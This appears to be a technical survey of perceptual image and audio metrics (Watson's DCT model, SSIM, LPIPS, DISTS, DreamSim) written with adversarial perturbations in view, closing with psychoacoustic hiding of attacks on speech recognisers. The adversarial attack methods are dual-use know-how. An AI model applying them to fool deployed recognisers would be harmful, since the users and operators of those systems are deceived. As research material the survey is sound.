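The simplest way to use such thresholds is to set each step in the quantisation matrix to twice the threshold for its pattern, so that no single error can exceed its threshold. Watson (1993), in *Visual optimization of DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, pointed out that these thresholds apply to patterns on plain grey, whereas the visibility of an error depends on the image around it. Errors that are invisible individually can also be visible together, and the rule doesn't help an engineer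 who has too few bits to keep every error invisible. His model deals with these problems in five stages.

**Base threshold.** The model starts with a table t, where t_ij is the smallest coefficient of pattern i,j that people can see on a uniform background of average brightness. Watson took the values from measurements by Heidi Peterson, Albert Ahumada and others. His examples assume a display with 32 pixels per degree.

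**Local brightness.** People need a larger change to notice a pattern on a bright background than on a dark one. For block k, the model scales the base threshold by the block's DC coefficient c_00k, relative to the value for average brightness:

$$t_{ijk} = t_{ij}\left(\frac{c_{00k}}{\bar c_{00}}\right)^{0.649}$$

This formula uses the coefficient computed without subtracting 128 from the pixel values, so a block of average brightness gives 8 × 128, or 1,024. A base threshold of 4 rises to about 6.3 in a block twice as bright as average and falls to about 2.6 in a block half as bright. Another version of the paper, Watson's *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, describes the rule as quite accurate above about 10 candelas per square metre, the brightness of a dim area on a typical screen. In darker areas the formula sets the threshold too low, which is safer than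 setting it too high.

**Contrast masking.** A strong pattern in the original makes it harder to see an error in the same pattern. If c is the original coefficient, the visibility threshold becomes

$$m_{ijk} = \max\big(t_{ijk},\; |c_{ijk}|^{w}\, t_{ijk}^{\,1-w}\big)$$

With w = 0 there is no masking, and with w = 1 the threshold is a fixed percentage of any coefficient above t. Watson used w = 0.7, which he described as a typical empirical value. He set w to 0 for the DC coefficient because the previous step already accounts for its effect.

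**Division by the threshold.** The model divides each error e by its own threshold:

$$d_{ijk} = \frac{e_{ijk}}{m_{ijk}}$$

The result is in just-noticeable differences. A value of 1 means the error would be at the limit of visibility if it were the only one in the picture.

**Pooling.** For each pattern, the model combines the errors from all the blocks:

$$p_{ij} = \Big(\sum_k |d_{ijk}|^{\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

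The exponent of 4 comes from experiments on how people detect several faint patterns at once, where each added pattern gives them another chance to notice something. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,024 blocks. If one pattern has an error of half a threshold in every block, the pooled value is 0.5 × 1,024^¼, or about 2.8, well above the limit of 1. Each error would have to be below 0.18 to meet that limit. This matters for adversarial perturbations, which often alter every block of an image slightly.

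Pooling again over the 64 patterns gives a single score. Watson used an infinite exponent for this step, which makes the score the largest of the 64 values, because he could then adjust each step in the matrix separately until its pooled error reached a chosen target. He judged the resulting matrices better than ones that ignored the image, based on pictures compressed to a quarter of a bit per pixel. He printed a few examples but did not run a test with viewers.

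Watson's model is closely related to the pixel norms that most attacks use. The DCT, as JPEG scales it, preserves the L2 norm (the root of the summed squares), so a perturbation has the same L2 norm in DCT coefficients as in pixels. Watson's score would equal this norm if every threshold were 1 and both pooling exponents were 2. The model adds a separate threshold for every pattern in every block.

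### Rocks and sky

Suppose a pattern has a base threshold of 4 in blocks of average brightness. In a block that shows rocks, the original coefficient might be 40, which gives a threshold of 40^0.7 × 4^0.3, or about 20. An error of 10 is then half a just-noticeable difference. In a block that shows clear sky, the coefficient is close to zero, so the threshold stays at 4 and the same error is 2.5 just-noticeable differences. Ho and Wookey's photographs of noise over sky and over rocks fit this prediction.

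The size of the effect depends heavily on the exponent w. Watson and colleagues measured masking in 1994 by adding a faint test pattern to a stronger one. Fitting the formula to their results gave a w of 0.32, less than half the value in the 1993 model. The table gives the threshold for each exponent and, in brackets, an error of 10 converted to just-noticeable differences.

| Original coefficient | Threshold with w = 0.7 | Threshold with w = 0.32 |
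|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 (2.5) | 4.0 (2.5) |
| 10 | 7.6 (1.3) | 5.4 (1.9) |
| 40 | 20.0 (0.5) | 8.4 (1.2) |
| 100 | 38.1 (0.3) | 11.3 (0.9) |

With the lower exponent, the error among the rocks is slightly above the threshold instead of well below it. But that exponent comes from a single observer, one of the authors, looking at isolated patterns a quarter of a degree wide, so it isn't reliable for photographs either. An attacker who relies on an exponent of 0.7 could overestimate how much error a texture will hide.

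The same experiment showed that a pattern also masks others of similar frequency, an effect the 1993 model leaves out. A version with no masking had an average squared error of 18.5 squared decibels. Including masking within the same pattern reduced this only to 16.5, while allowing for masking between patterns reduced it to 8.95. Without masking between patterns, the model underestimates how much error a block with many strong patterns can hide.

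The researchers had also excluded four measurements in which a faint mask made the test pattern easier to see, an effect others had already documented. They thought this effect unlikely in natural images, where an error seldom lines up with the same pattern across many blocks.

The model can fail in the opposite direction at the edge of an object. If a block contains a strip of rock and a larger area of sky, the rock produces large coefficients, which raise the thresholds for the whole block. Each DCT pattern covers all 64 pixels, so the error these thresholds allow also spreads into the sky, which has no texture to mask it. This is the visual counterpart of pre-echo, and it causes the faint ripples around lettering in heavily compressed JPEGs.

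The measurements were also made at the limit of visibility, but compression often produces errors beyond it. Watson found that his two test images had perceptual errors above about 2 at useful rates below 2 bits per pixel. The model then has to rank visible errors, and experiments on the faintest visible patterns don't show whether an error of 6 units looks twice as bad as an error of 3.

### Colour

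People see fine detail in brightness better than fine detail in colour. JPEG encoders usually convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel, Y, and two colour channels, Cb and Cr, which record how far the colour is shifted towards blue and towards red. Many then store the colour channels at a lower resolution. Halving the width of these two channels leaves an average of two values per pixel instead of three, before any other compression.

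The encoder can also use larger steps for colour. The first row of the standard's example matrix for the colour channels is 17, 18, 24, 47, followed by four entries of 99, so the step for the fourth pattern is about three times the one for brightness. *Perceptual optimization of DCT color quantization matrices* (Watson, 1994) extended Watson's method to design a separate matrix for each channel. *Visibility of Wavelet Quantization Noise* (Watson, Yang and colleagues, 1997) reports separate thresholds for Y, Cb and Cr in wavelet compression.

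A different line of research measures how far apart two colours look. In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination, known as the CIE from its French name, introduced the CIELAB system, which gives each colour a lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and two coordinates, one from green to red and the other from blue to yellow. The CIE intended equal distances in this space to look equally large, but the distances overstate differences between vivid colours. Its CIEDE2000 formula, from 2001, corrects for this and several other faults:

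$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}}$$

The three differences are in lightness, in chroma (the distance from grey) and in hue, after a small adjustment to the green-to-red coordinate. The k factors allow for viewing conditions and are normally 1. R_T corrects an irregularity among blues. The S terms play a part similar to Watson's thresholds, since each one reduces the weight of a difference where people are less sensitive to it. For chroma,

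$$S_C = 1 + 0.045\,\bar C'$$

where C̄′ is the average chroma of the two colours. A chroma difference of 3 therefore counts as nearly 3 units between two near-greys, but only about 0.9 units between two vivid colours with a chroma of 50.

As a rule of thumb, one CIEDE2000 unit is the smallest difference that people can see between two large, plain patches side by side in good light. This doesn't carry over directly to photographs. A program that applies the formula to an image compares each pixel only with the one in the same position in the other image. The score therefore ignores masking and viewing distance, and a difference of several units in a single pixel may be invisible. CIEDE2000 is better suited to measuring a slight colour shift across a whole wall than to measuring noise, and Watson's model is better for noise.

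### From Watson's model to a training loss

Czolbe, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model*, adapted the model to train networks that produce images. They used variational autoencoders, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another reconstructs it. After training, the second network can turn random numbers into new images. If the loss is the squared error between pixels, these images tend to be blurred. The network can't predict exactly where each strand of hair lies, for example, so it minimizes the expected squared error by averaging over the likely positions.

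They made five changes to the model. The first was to replace the maximum in the masking formula, which has a sharp corner where its two terms are equal, with a smooth version:

$$\mathrm{smax}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 e^{x_1} + x_2 e^{x_2}}{e^{x_1} + e^{x_2}}$$

For values of 4 and 20 this is almost exactly 20, and for 2 and 4 it is about 3.8. Researchers can hold these thresholds fixed during optimisation, as Zhen and colleagues did with theirs, so the corner matters mainly when the thresholds' parameters are also being learned, as they are here.

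The second change deals with small shifts of the image, which Czolbe (2020), in *Compression for better image generation*, names as a weakness of traditional distance measures. The DCT has the same weakness. If a block contains stripes eight pixels wide from one light band to the next, a shift of two pixels can take the matching coefficient from its full value to zero. Czolbe and colleagues used a Fourier transform instead, which separates the strength of each pattern (its amplitude) from its position (its phase). A shift changes only the phase, at least if nothing new enters the block at its edge. Their loss applies Watson's formula to the amplitudes A and adds a separate term for the phases Φ:

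$$L = L_{\text{Watson}}(A, A') + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ij}\,\arccos\big[\cos(\Phi_{ijk} - \Phi'_{ijk})\big]$$

The second term is the angle between the two phases, weighted for each pattern by a learned w_ij (unrelated to the masking exponent). A shift still adds to the loss, but the weights can keep the increase small.

Third, they shifted the block grid by a random amount, up to four pixels in each direction, at every training step. With a fixed grid, the network had learned to produce images with visible seams between blocks, because the loss never compared pixels across those boundaries. Fourth, they computed the loss separately for Y, Cb and Cr and added the results with learned weights.

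The last change was to refit all the parameters to human choices. With Watson's original values, the model underestimated differences in images with a lot of fine detail. That suits a codec, which can save space by dropping noisy texture, but it could lead a generative network to add unnatural noise. The training data contained 151,400 sets, each with two distorted versions of a small image between which people had to choose. The refitted loss predicts which of two distortions looks worse, whereas Watson's original score was in multiples of a detection threshold. No particular value of the refitted loss marks the limit of visibility, so an attacker who used it to set a perturbation budget would have to find that limit in a new experiment.

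The new loss agreed with human choices held out of training considerably better than squared error or SSIM did, but less well than two versions of LPIPS. The ranking changed when the researchers used the same measures to train networks on photographs of celebrities. Judging the results by eye, they found that the new loss produced sharp faces with few flaws, though the skin was too smooth. SSIM left hair and backgrounds blurred. One version of LPIPS gave finer detail but added grid-like patterns, and the other produced stronger flaws still. On handwritten digits, the second version's output wasn't recognisable as digits. The new loss was also faster than the better version of LPIPS, taking 16 seconds rather than 57 for 500 steps on colour images, and it used about a twentieth of the memory.

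No outside viewers rated the generated images, and the researchers chose one of the training settings by eye. They published their code so that others could generate more samples. In the published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer noted that the comparison lacked a network trained on plain squared error, the loss that the paper set out to improve on. Still, the failure of LPIPS on the digits was too obvious to need a formal test. Czolbe and colleagues attribute it to how little the digits resemble the images used to tune LPIPS. They attribute the flaws in the generated photographs to the networks inside LPIPS, which learned to recognise objects and so to ignore noise, blur and similar faults. A measure can predict people's choices between ready-made distortions and still give low scores to visible distortions that an optimiser finds.

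## Structural similarity and distances between network features

SSIM, LPIPS and most later image metrics estimate how similar two images seem, not whether people can see the difference. The same is true of Czolbe and colleagues' refitted version of Watson's model.

### Visibility and similarity

A threshold model measures how different two images look in units of just-noticeable differences, while a similarity score D only ranks differences. If D(x, a) is smaller than D(x, b), most people should say that a looks closer to x than b does. Squaring every value of D would leave these predictions unchanged, so no number of such comparisons can show the value of D at which a difference becomes visible.

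A detection experiment may find a similarity score that separates visible from invisible changes for some images. That cutoff will work for every image only if the score also ranks barely visible changes of every kind correctly, and tests on plainly visible damage don't show whether it does. An attack that has to be imperceptible therefore needs a threshold model or a similarity score calibrated against detection.

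*Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004) introduced SSIM to grade compressed images. Visibility thresholds may not reliably predict how people judge errors well above those thresholds, and people don't mind every change they can see. If all the brightness values in a photograph are multiplied by a constant, viewers may notice at once and still think the picture is fine. SSIM therefore measures how much of the image's structure, the pattern that neighbouring pixels form, survives.

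### Brightness, contrast and structure

The light that reaches a camera from a surface is the illumination multiplied by the fraction that the surface reflects. The shapes of objects don't depend on the illumination, so SSIM separates the brightness and contrast of a small patch from its pattern. For an original patch x and an altered patch y, let μ be the mean pixel value and σ the standard deviation, which measures contrast. The covariance is positive when the two patches tend to be bright in the same places:

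$$\sigma_{xy} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu_x)(y_i-\mu_y)$$

To compare two positive numbers a and b, SSIM uses 2ab/(a² + b²). This equals 1 when the numbers are the same and less otherwise, because a² + b² exceeds 2ab by (a − b)². Only their ratio matters, so a 10 per cent difference always gives 0.995. For brightness, this roughly agrees with Weber's law, which states that the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the background level. For contrast, it makes a given change count for less in a patch that already has a lot of contrast, as masking does. The third term is the correlation between the patches, which compares their patterns alone:

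$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_3}$$

The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is almost black or almost flat. For pixel values from 0 to 255, Wang and colleagues set C₁ to (0.01 × 255)², or 6.5, and C₂ to (0.03 × 255)², or 58.5, and described the choice as somewhat arbitrary. SSIM is the product of the three terms. With C₃ set to half of C₂, the top of the contrast term cancels the bottom of the structure term, which leaves

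$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Identical patches score 1. Swapping the light and dark areas of one patch can make the score negative.

### Two changes of equal norm

In an example patch of 16 pixels, half have the value 90 and half have 110. The mean is 100 and the variance (σ²) is 1,600/15, or about 106.7. One alteration adds 10 to every pixel. Another, which resembles noise, adds 10 to half the pixels of each value and subtracts 10 from the rest. Both alterations have an L2 norm of √(16 × 10²), or 40.

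The brightening changes only the first term, to (2 × 100 × 110 + 6.5)/(100² + 110² + 6.5), or 0.995. The noise leaves the mean at 100 but doubles the variance to 213.3. The covariance is 106.7, so the score is (2 × 106.7 + 58.5)/(106.7 + 213.3 + 58.5), or 0.72. The contrast term falls to 0.95 and the structure term to 0.75.

| Original patch | Every pixel 10 brighter | Half the pixels 10 brighter, half 10 darker |
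|---|---|---|
| All pixels at 100 | 0.995 | 0.35 |
| Half at 90, half at 110 | 0.995 | 0.72 |
| Half at 60, half at 140 | 0.995 | 0.97 |

In the last column, as in Watson's model, noise counts heavily on a flat surface and very little in a strong texture. But the scores can't serve as visibility limits. Noise of only 1 level up or down on the flat patch, which nobody would notice, would score 0.982. Brightening the patch by 10 levels scores higher, at 0.995, though people can easily see the change when they compare it with the original. A budget that required at least 0.99 would therefore allow the brightening but rule out the invisible noise.

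The SSIM score for a whole image is the average of the scores for 11-by-11-pixel windows around each pixel, with more weight given to the centre of each window. This average can hide a small, conspicuous flaw. If 1 per cent of the windows score 0 and the rest score 1, the image scores 0.99. Watson's pooling, with its exponent of 4, gives more weight to the worst errors.

### SSIM against people's ratings

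Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of boats in five ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210, equivalent to changing every pixel by 14.5 levels. The five images differ greatly in quality, but mean squared error can't distinguish them. Their SSIM scores were 0.99 for a brighter version, 0.92 for one with stretched contrast, 0.77 for one with scattered black and white dots, 0.71 for a blurred one and 0.69 for a heavily compressed JPEG.

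"Image Quality Assessment: From Error Visibility to Structural Similarity" compared SSIM scores with human ratings of 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs. Most of the raters were male college students. After a curve was fitted between scores and ratings, the correlation was 0.967 for SSIM and 0.905 for PSNR, a logarithmic form of mean squared error. A commercial model of error visibility from the Sarnoff Corporation reached 0.956, so SSIM was only slightly better than the older approach. The test covered only distortion from JPEG and its successor JPEG2000, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of distortion.

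In another experiment, they used gradients to search for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM at a fixed mean squared error of 2,500, which is a root-mean-square error of 50 levels per pixel. Starting from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, they reached a high of 0.93 and a low of −0.54. The high-scoring image preserved the original's local structures very well. An optimiser that only has to keep SSIM high can therefore make very large changes to pixel values.

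Like the DCT, SSIM is sensitive to small shifts, which can make the correlation between two striped patches negative. Comparing activations inside a neural network is one way to make a measure less sensitive to exact position.

### Feature losses

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the image contains the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply filters to these maps to detect more complex patterns. Between some layers, the network shrinks the maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which discards some information about position.

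Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, used a network called VGG-16 that had already learned to classify photographs. They kept its weights fixed and measured the distance between two images in its activations:

$$\ell_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j}\,\big\lVert \phi_j(\hat y) - \phi_j(y)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here, ŷ is the image that another network produced, y is the target, and φ_j is the output of layer j, which has C_j maps of H_j by W_j values. Images optimised to minimise this loss in an early layer were visually indistinguishable from the target. In later layers, the optimised images kept the target's content and layout but not its colour, texture or exact shapes. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants a change to stay invisible.

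In upscaling, many detailed images can shrink to the same small one, so a pixel loss leads to blur, as it does in variational autoencoders. Suppose an edge is equally likely to lie in either of two places, so that a row of pixels is 0, 0, 1, 1 or 0, 1, 1, 1. If the network outputs one of these rows, its squared error is 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. If it outputs the blurred row 0, 0.5, 1, 1, the error is always 0.25. Now suppose the loss compares only the largest step between neighbouring pixels, as an edge filter followed by pooling might do. This step is 1 in both sharp rows and 0.5 in the blurred one, so either sharp row has no error and the blurred row has an error of 0.25. Real layers keep more information about position than this, but the feature loss still pushes the network towards sharp edges.

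Johnson and colleagues trained the same upscaling network with each loss, on the same data, to enlarge images by factors of 4 and 8. The feature loss gave sharper edges and finer details, such as eyelashes. In a picture of a horse and rider, it sharpened their outlines but left the trees behind them soft. The researchers took this as a sign that VGG's training to recognize objects was helping. The feature loss also added a faint cross-hatch pattern, visible under magnification, and its images scored lower on PSNR and SSIM. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and ran no test with viewers.

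Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, so there is no correct output to compare pixel by pixel. Johnson and colleagues used the feature loss to preserve the photograph's content and added a second loss for the style. The style loss compares how strongly each pair of feature maps is active in the same places, averaged over the image, so it captures which colours and textures occur together but not where. An earlier method by Gatys and colleagues minimised the same losses separately for every picture and took about 16 seconds for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Johnson and colleagues' trained network produced similar results in 0.015 seconds.

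### LPIPS

By 2018, many researchers were calling such losses perceptual, but there was little evidence of how well they matched perception. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected 484,000 human judgements to find out, and used some of them to tune a metric they named LPIPS:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

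Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a classification network and reads the activations from several layers, usually five. At each position in a layer, the activations from all the channels form a vector, which LPIPS scales to a length of 1. It subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each channel's difference by a learned weight, then squares the results and adds them up. It averages these sums over all positions in each layer and adds the layers' averages to get the distance between the images.

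Because of the scaling, only the relative strengths of the channels affect the distance. With two channels and weights of 1, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. Activations of (4, 3) become (0.8, 0.6), which is a distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 from the other two.

The judgements came from online workers, who saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two damaged versions and chose the one closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues picked small patches so that people would attend more to low-level appearance than to the objects shown. The damage in the training set included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes and compression, alone and in combination, and the flaws of 96 image-producing networks. The test set also included the output of real programs for upscaling, deblurring, colourising and adding frames to video. Czolbe and colleagues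 later refitted Watson's model to the training set.

To learn the weights, a small extra network G converts the two distances into the probability that people choose the second version. With h as the share of people who did choose it, training minimises

$$\mathcal L = -h\log G(d_0,d_1) - (1-h)\log\big(1-G(d_0,d_1)\big)$$

In the standard version, the classification network stays fixed and training adjusts only the channel weights, of which there are 1,152 when the network is AlexNet. Training keeps these weights from going below zero so that a larger difference in a channel can never make two images count as closer. With AlexNet, about half of the channel weights ended at zero, including four-fifths of those in the first layer.

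Five people judged each test example. The table gives the average percentage of them who agreed with each metric, where guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Damage made for the study | Output of real programs | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (L2) | 68.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 69.7 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Network with random weights | 70.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| Network with filters from clustering | 74.8 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
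| Network trained without labels (BiGAN) | 76.4 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| AlexNet trained to classify | 76.8 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet with LPIPS weights | 78.7 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People | 82.6 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

SSIM did no better than pixel error, partly because the tests included shifts and warps, which it was not designed to handle. LPIPS closed more than half of the gap between SSIM's score and the human score. A metric can also score higher than people do. If four people out of five choose the same version, a metric that chooses it too scores 80 per cent, but two randomly chosen people agree only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

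Zhang and colleagues also ran a test closer to detection. Workers saw an original patch and a damaged one for a second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. They judged 27.9 per cent of the damaged patches to be the same as the original. Metrics that did well on the forced choices also tended to do well at ranking these pairs by how easily people confused them, with a correlation of 0.928 between the two results. This is decent evidence that the forced choices reflect more than personal taste. It doesn't establish an LPIPS distance below which people can't see a difference, and a viewer who can study both images side by side will notice more than one who has to remember the first.

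### Why the features track human judgement

The network's architecture appears to explain only a small part of the improvement over pixel error in the table. Local filters and pooling make a comparison less sensitive to exact positions even without training, but a network with random weights gained only 1.1 points, while the trained AlexNet gained 5.7. Architecture may contribute more in other designs, as other researchers have since adapted untrained networks into perceptual metrics.

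Another explanation is that the filters come to match the statistics of natural images. In the clustering version, k-means set the filters to patterns common in photographs, without training on a task. This gained 3.4 points, more than half of AlexNet's improvement.

Zhang and colleagues favour the broader explanation that any system, whether a network or an animal, will come to represent images in a similar way if it learns to predict important structure in the world. Networks that had learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, or to generate images, agreed with people almost as well as networks trained on labels. Among networks similar to AlexNet, classification accuracy and agreement with people had a correlation of 0.64. Zhang and colleagues also cite findings that networks which perform better on vision tasks are better models of activity in the macaque visual cortex.

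Training a network to classify images seems to improve its agreement with human judgments of similarity only up to a point. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a result by Kumar and colleagues that this agreement can fall as classification accuracy rises. One likely reason is that a better classifier discards more of the detail that people see but that doesn't affect the label, such as slight blur or grain. The paper questions whether deep features are necessary and proposes a metric based on linear prediction. It also describes PIM, a learned metric that uses no human labels and performs competitively with LPIPS on the same data.

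In Zhang and colleagues' results, an AlexNet trained from scratch on the human choices scored 70.2 per cent overall, slightly more than LPIPS with its classification features. Retraining the whole classification network on the choices improved its score on the damage created for the study, but lowered its score on the output of real programs from 65.0 to 64.3 per cent. Features learned for classification are therefore a convenient starting point that works well on new kinds of damage, but other training can do about as well.

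### DISTS and texture

Two photographs of different parts of the same lawn look alike, even though the blades of grass are in different places. SSIM and LPIPS both score a compressed copy of a grass image better than a new crop of the same grass, but people rank them the other way around. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced DISTS, which is designed to tolerate replacing one patch of a texture with another.

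DISTS applies SSIM's formulas to the feature maps of VGG-16 instead of to patches of pixels. For each map i, it computes one mean, one variance and one covariance over the whole image:

$$l_i = \frac{2\mu_{x,i}\,\mu_{y,i}+c_1}{\mu_{x,i}^2+\mu_{y,i}^2+c_1}, \qquad s_i = \frac{2\sigma_{xy,i}+c_2}{\sigma_{x,i}^2+\sigma_{y,i}^2+c_2}, \qquad D = 1-\sum_i(\alpha_i l_i + \beta_i s_i)$$

The first term compares texture and the second compares structure. A new crop of grass leaves the means almost unchanged but reduces the covariances to near zero, so the learned weights α and β determine how much it increases the distance. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights both to match people's ratings of damaged photographs and to keep the distance small between crops of the same texture. The means alone capture much of a texture's appearance. When the researchers adjusted random noise until its 1,475 means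 matched those of a texture, the result looked similar to that texture.

They made two other changes, which *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) also lists. DISTS replaces VGG's pooling with a smoother kind, and it includes the image itself among the feature maps, so that only identical images have a distance of zero. To show why this matters, Ding and colleagues started from noise and altered it to minimise its distance to a photograph. Minimising DISTS recovered the photograph, while minimising LPIPS recovered most of it but left visible flaws.

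The first column of their comparison, below, gives agreement with Zhang and colleagues' forced-choice data. The other columns give rank correlations (1 is a perfect match) with other human judgements.

| Metric | Forced choices | Rated photographs (TID2013) | Synthetic textures (SynTEX) | Damaged and resampled textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 64.0% | 0.727 | 0.620 | 0.307 |
| LPIPS | 69.2% | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.392 |
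| DISTS | 68.9% | 0.830 | 0.923 | 0.910 |

LPIPS ranks below SSIM on TID2013, a set of 3,000 damaged photographs. The version of LPIPS matters here. Ding and colleagues used VGG, but Zhang and colleagues had found that plain AlexNet features came close to the best metric on the same photographs when they averaged the results over several image sizes. DISTS also had an advantage because it had trained on similar ratings. Its result on the forced choices is more impressive because it nearly matched LPIPS without having trained on them. The last column comes from Ding and colleagues' own set of ten textures and ten viewers, but results on SynTEX, an existing database, support the same conclusion.

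This tolerance makes DISTS a poor guide to whether a viewer will detect a change. An attack that minimised DISTS could rearrange the texture of a lawn while increasing DISTS only slightly. The result might look natural to anyone who hadn't seen the original, but someone comparing the two images side by side can easily see that they differ.

### DreamSim and whole images

LPIPS was trained on small image patches, and its scores are a poor measure of whether two whole pictures share a layout, a pose or a number of objects. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 sets of three pictures, each showing the same kind of object. Online workers chose which of two pictures was more like the third. Over ten rounds, the researchers dropped every set on which people disagreed and kept 20,019, with an average of seven unanimous votes each.

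DreamSim combines three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, each of which turns a whole image into a list of numbers. It joins the lists and measures the angle between those of two images. Training changes only about 0.67 per cent of each network's parameters, using the loss

$$\mathcal L = \max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_0 - d_1)\,\bar y\big)$$

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the reference to the two pictures, and ȳ is 1 if people chose the second and −1 if they chose the first. The loss is zero once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05.

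DreamSim agreed with people on 96.16 per cent of the sets, compared with about 90 per cent for DINO without the extra training. These figures aren't comparable with the 69.8 per cent for LPIPS on Zhang and colleagues' data, because people often disagreed with one another on that data, while the DreamSim researchers had removed the hard cases from theirs.

Fu and colleagues also showed people pairs of pictures for half a second each, with another picture in between, and asked whether the two were the same. People called 20.4 per cent of the differing pairs identical. The metrics that did best on the forced choices did best here too. However, the test measures what people miss at a glance, so they could still notice an attack that passed it if they looked more closely. DreamSim depends more on the objects in the foreground than on the background, so a visible change behind the main subject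 may add little to the distance.

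## Adversarial audio hidden under the masking threshold

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser makes it transcribe a recording as a sentence of the attacker's choice, while people should still hear the original words. Researchers measure success with the word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the recogniser's output into the target sentence, divided by the number of words in the target. A rate of 0 means the output matches the target exactly. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the output contains many extra words.

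The two methods that introduced masking thresholds to these attacks date from 2018 and 2019. Developers have since moved to larger recognisers trained on more speech, so the success rates from those years are out of date. The listening tests remain more relevant because human hearing hasn't changed.

### Noise in the pauses

Carlini and Wagner extended their image attack to speech in 2018. They limited the L∞ norm of the perturbation, so no single value in the waveform could change by more than a fixed amount. Qin and colleagues point out that this adds a small perturbation consistently throughout the recording. Speech varies much more in loudness, so a perturbation that a loud vowel masks completely can be obvious in the pause that follows.

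Researchers usually reported the size of an adversarial perturbation by comparing its peak level with the recording's, and they considered anything below −32 dB acceptable. If the speech peaks at 70 dB, a perturbation at −32 dB peaks at 38 dB. During a pause, no speech masks the perturbation. The threshold in quiet is about 3 dB at 1 kHz, so a listener in a quiet room will hear a hiss.

*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) examined whether people notice such perturbations. The study had 36 participants, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers. The study's demonstration page has clips at −25, −30, −32 and −35 dB and describes the perturbations as easily detectable even at the low levels. Vadillo and Santana also proposed a stricter measure that accounts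 for where in a recording a perturbation is easiest to hear. It rates the −30 dB clip at −13 dB and the −35 dB clip at −8 dB, reversing their order. Vadillo told the University of the Basque Country that the problem remains open because different kinds of audio will probably need different metrics.

### Scaling the gradient

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used the masking threshold to control where the perturbation grows. The attack targeted Kaldi, a free speech-recognition toolkit. Kaldi splits a recording into short frames and analyses the frequencies in each one. A neural network then estimates which speech sound each frame contains, and a search finds the most likely sequence of words. The attack follows the gradient back through the network and the frequency analysis to the waveform.

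At each step, the program calculates how much room the perturbation has left at time t and frequency k. With H as the masking threshold and D as the level of the perturbation, both in decibels, the room is

$$R(t,k) = \max\big(H(t,k) - D(t,k) + \lambda,\; 0\big)$$

where λ is a tolerance that allows the perturbation to exceed the threshold. The program rescales R and H to run from 0 to 1 over the whole recording, written R̂ and Ĥ, and multiplies the gradient by both:

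$$\nabla X^*(t,k) = \nabla X(t,k)\cdot \hat R(t,k)\cdot \hat H(t,k)$$

For example, if a component has a threshold of 50 dB, a perturbation of 40 dB and a tolerance of 20 dB, the room left, R, is 50 + 20 − 40 = 30 dB. If R runs from 0 to 60 dB across the recording, R̂ is 0.5, and the component changes half as fast as it otherwise would, before the program applies Ĥ. R̂ reaches zero when the perturbation is at 70 dB, which is 20 dB above the threshold and a hundred times its power.

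The multipliers can slow or stop the growth of a perturbation, but they are never negative, so they don't reduce it once it exceeds the threshold. Frames also overlap, and a change to one frequency affects its neighbours. As a result, some of the perturbation can exceed the threshold even with a tolerance of zero.

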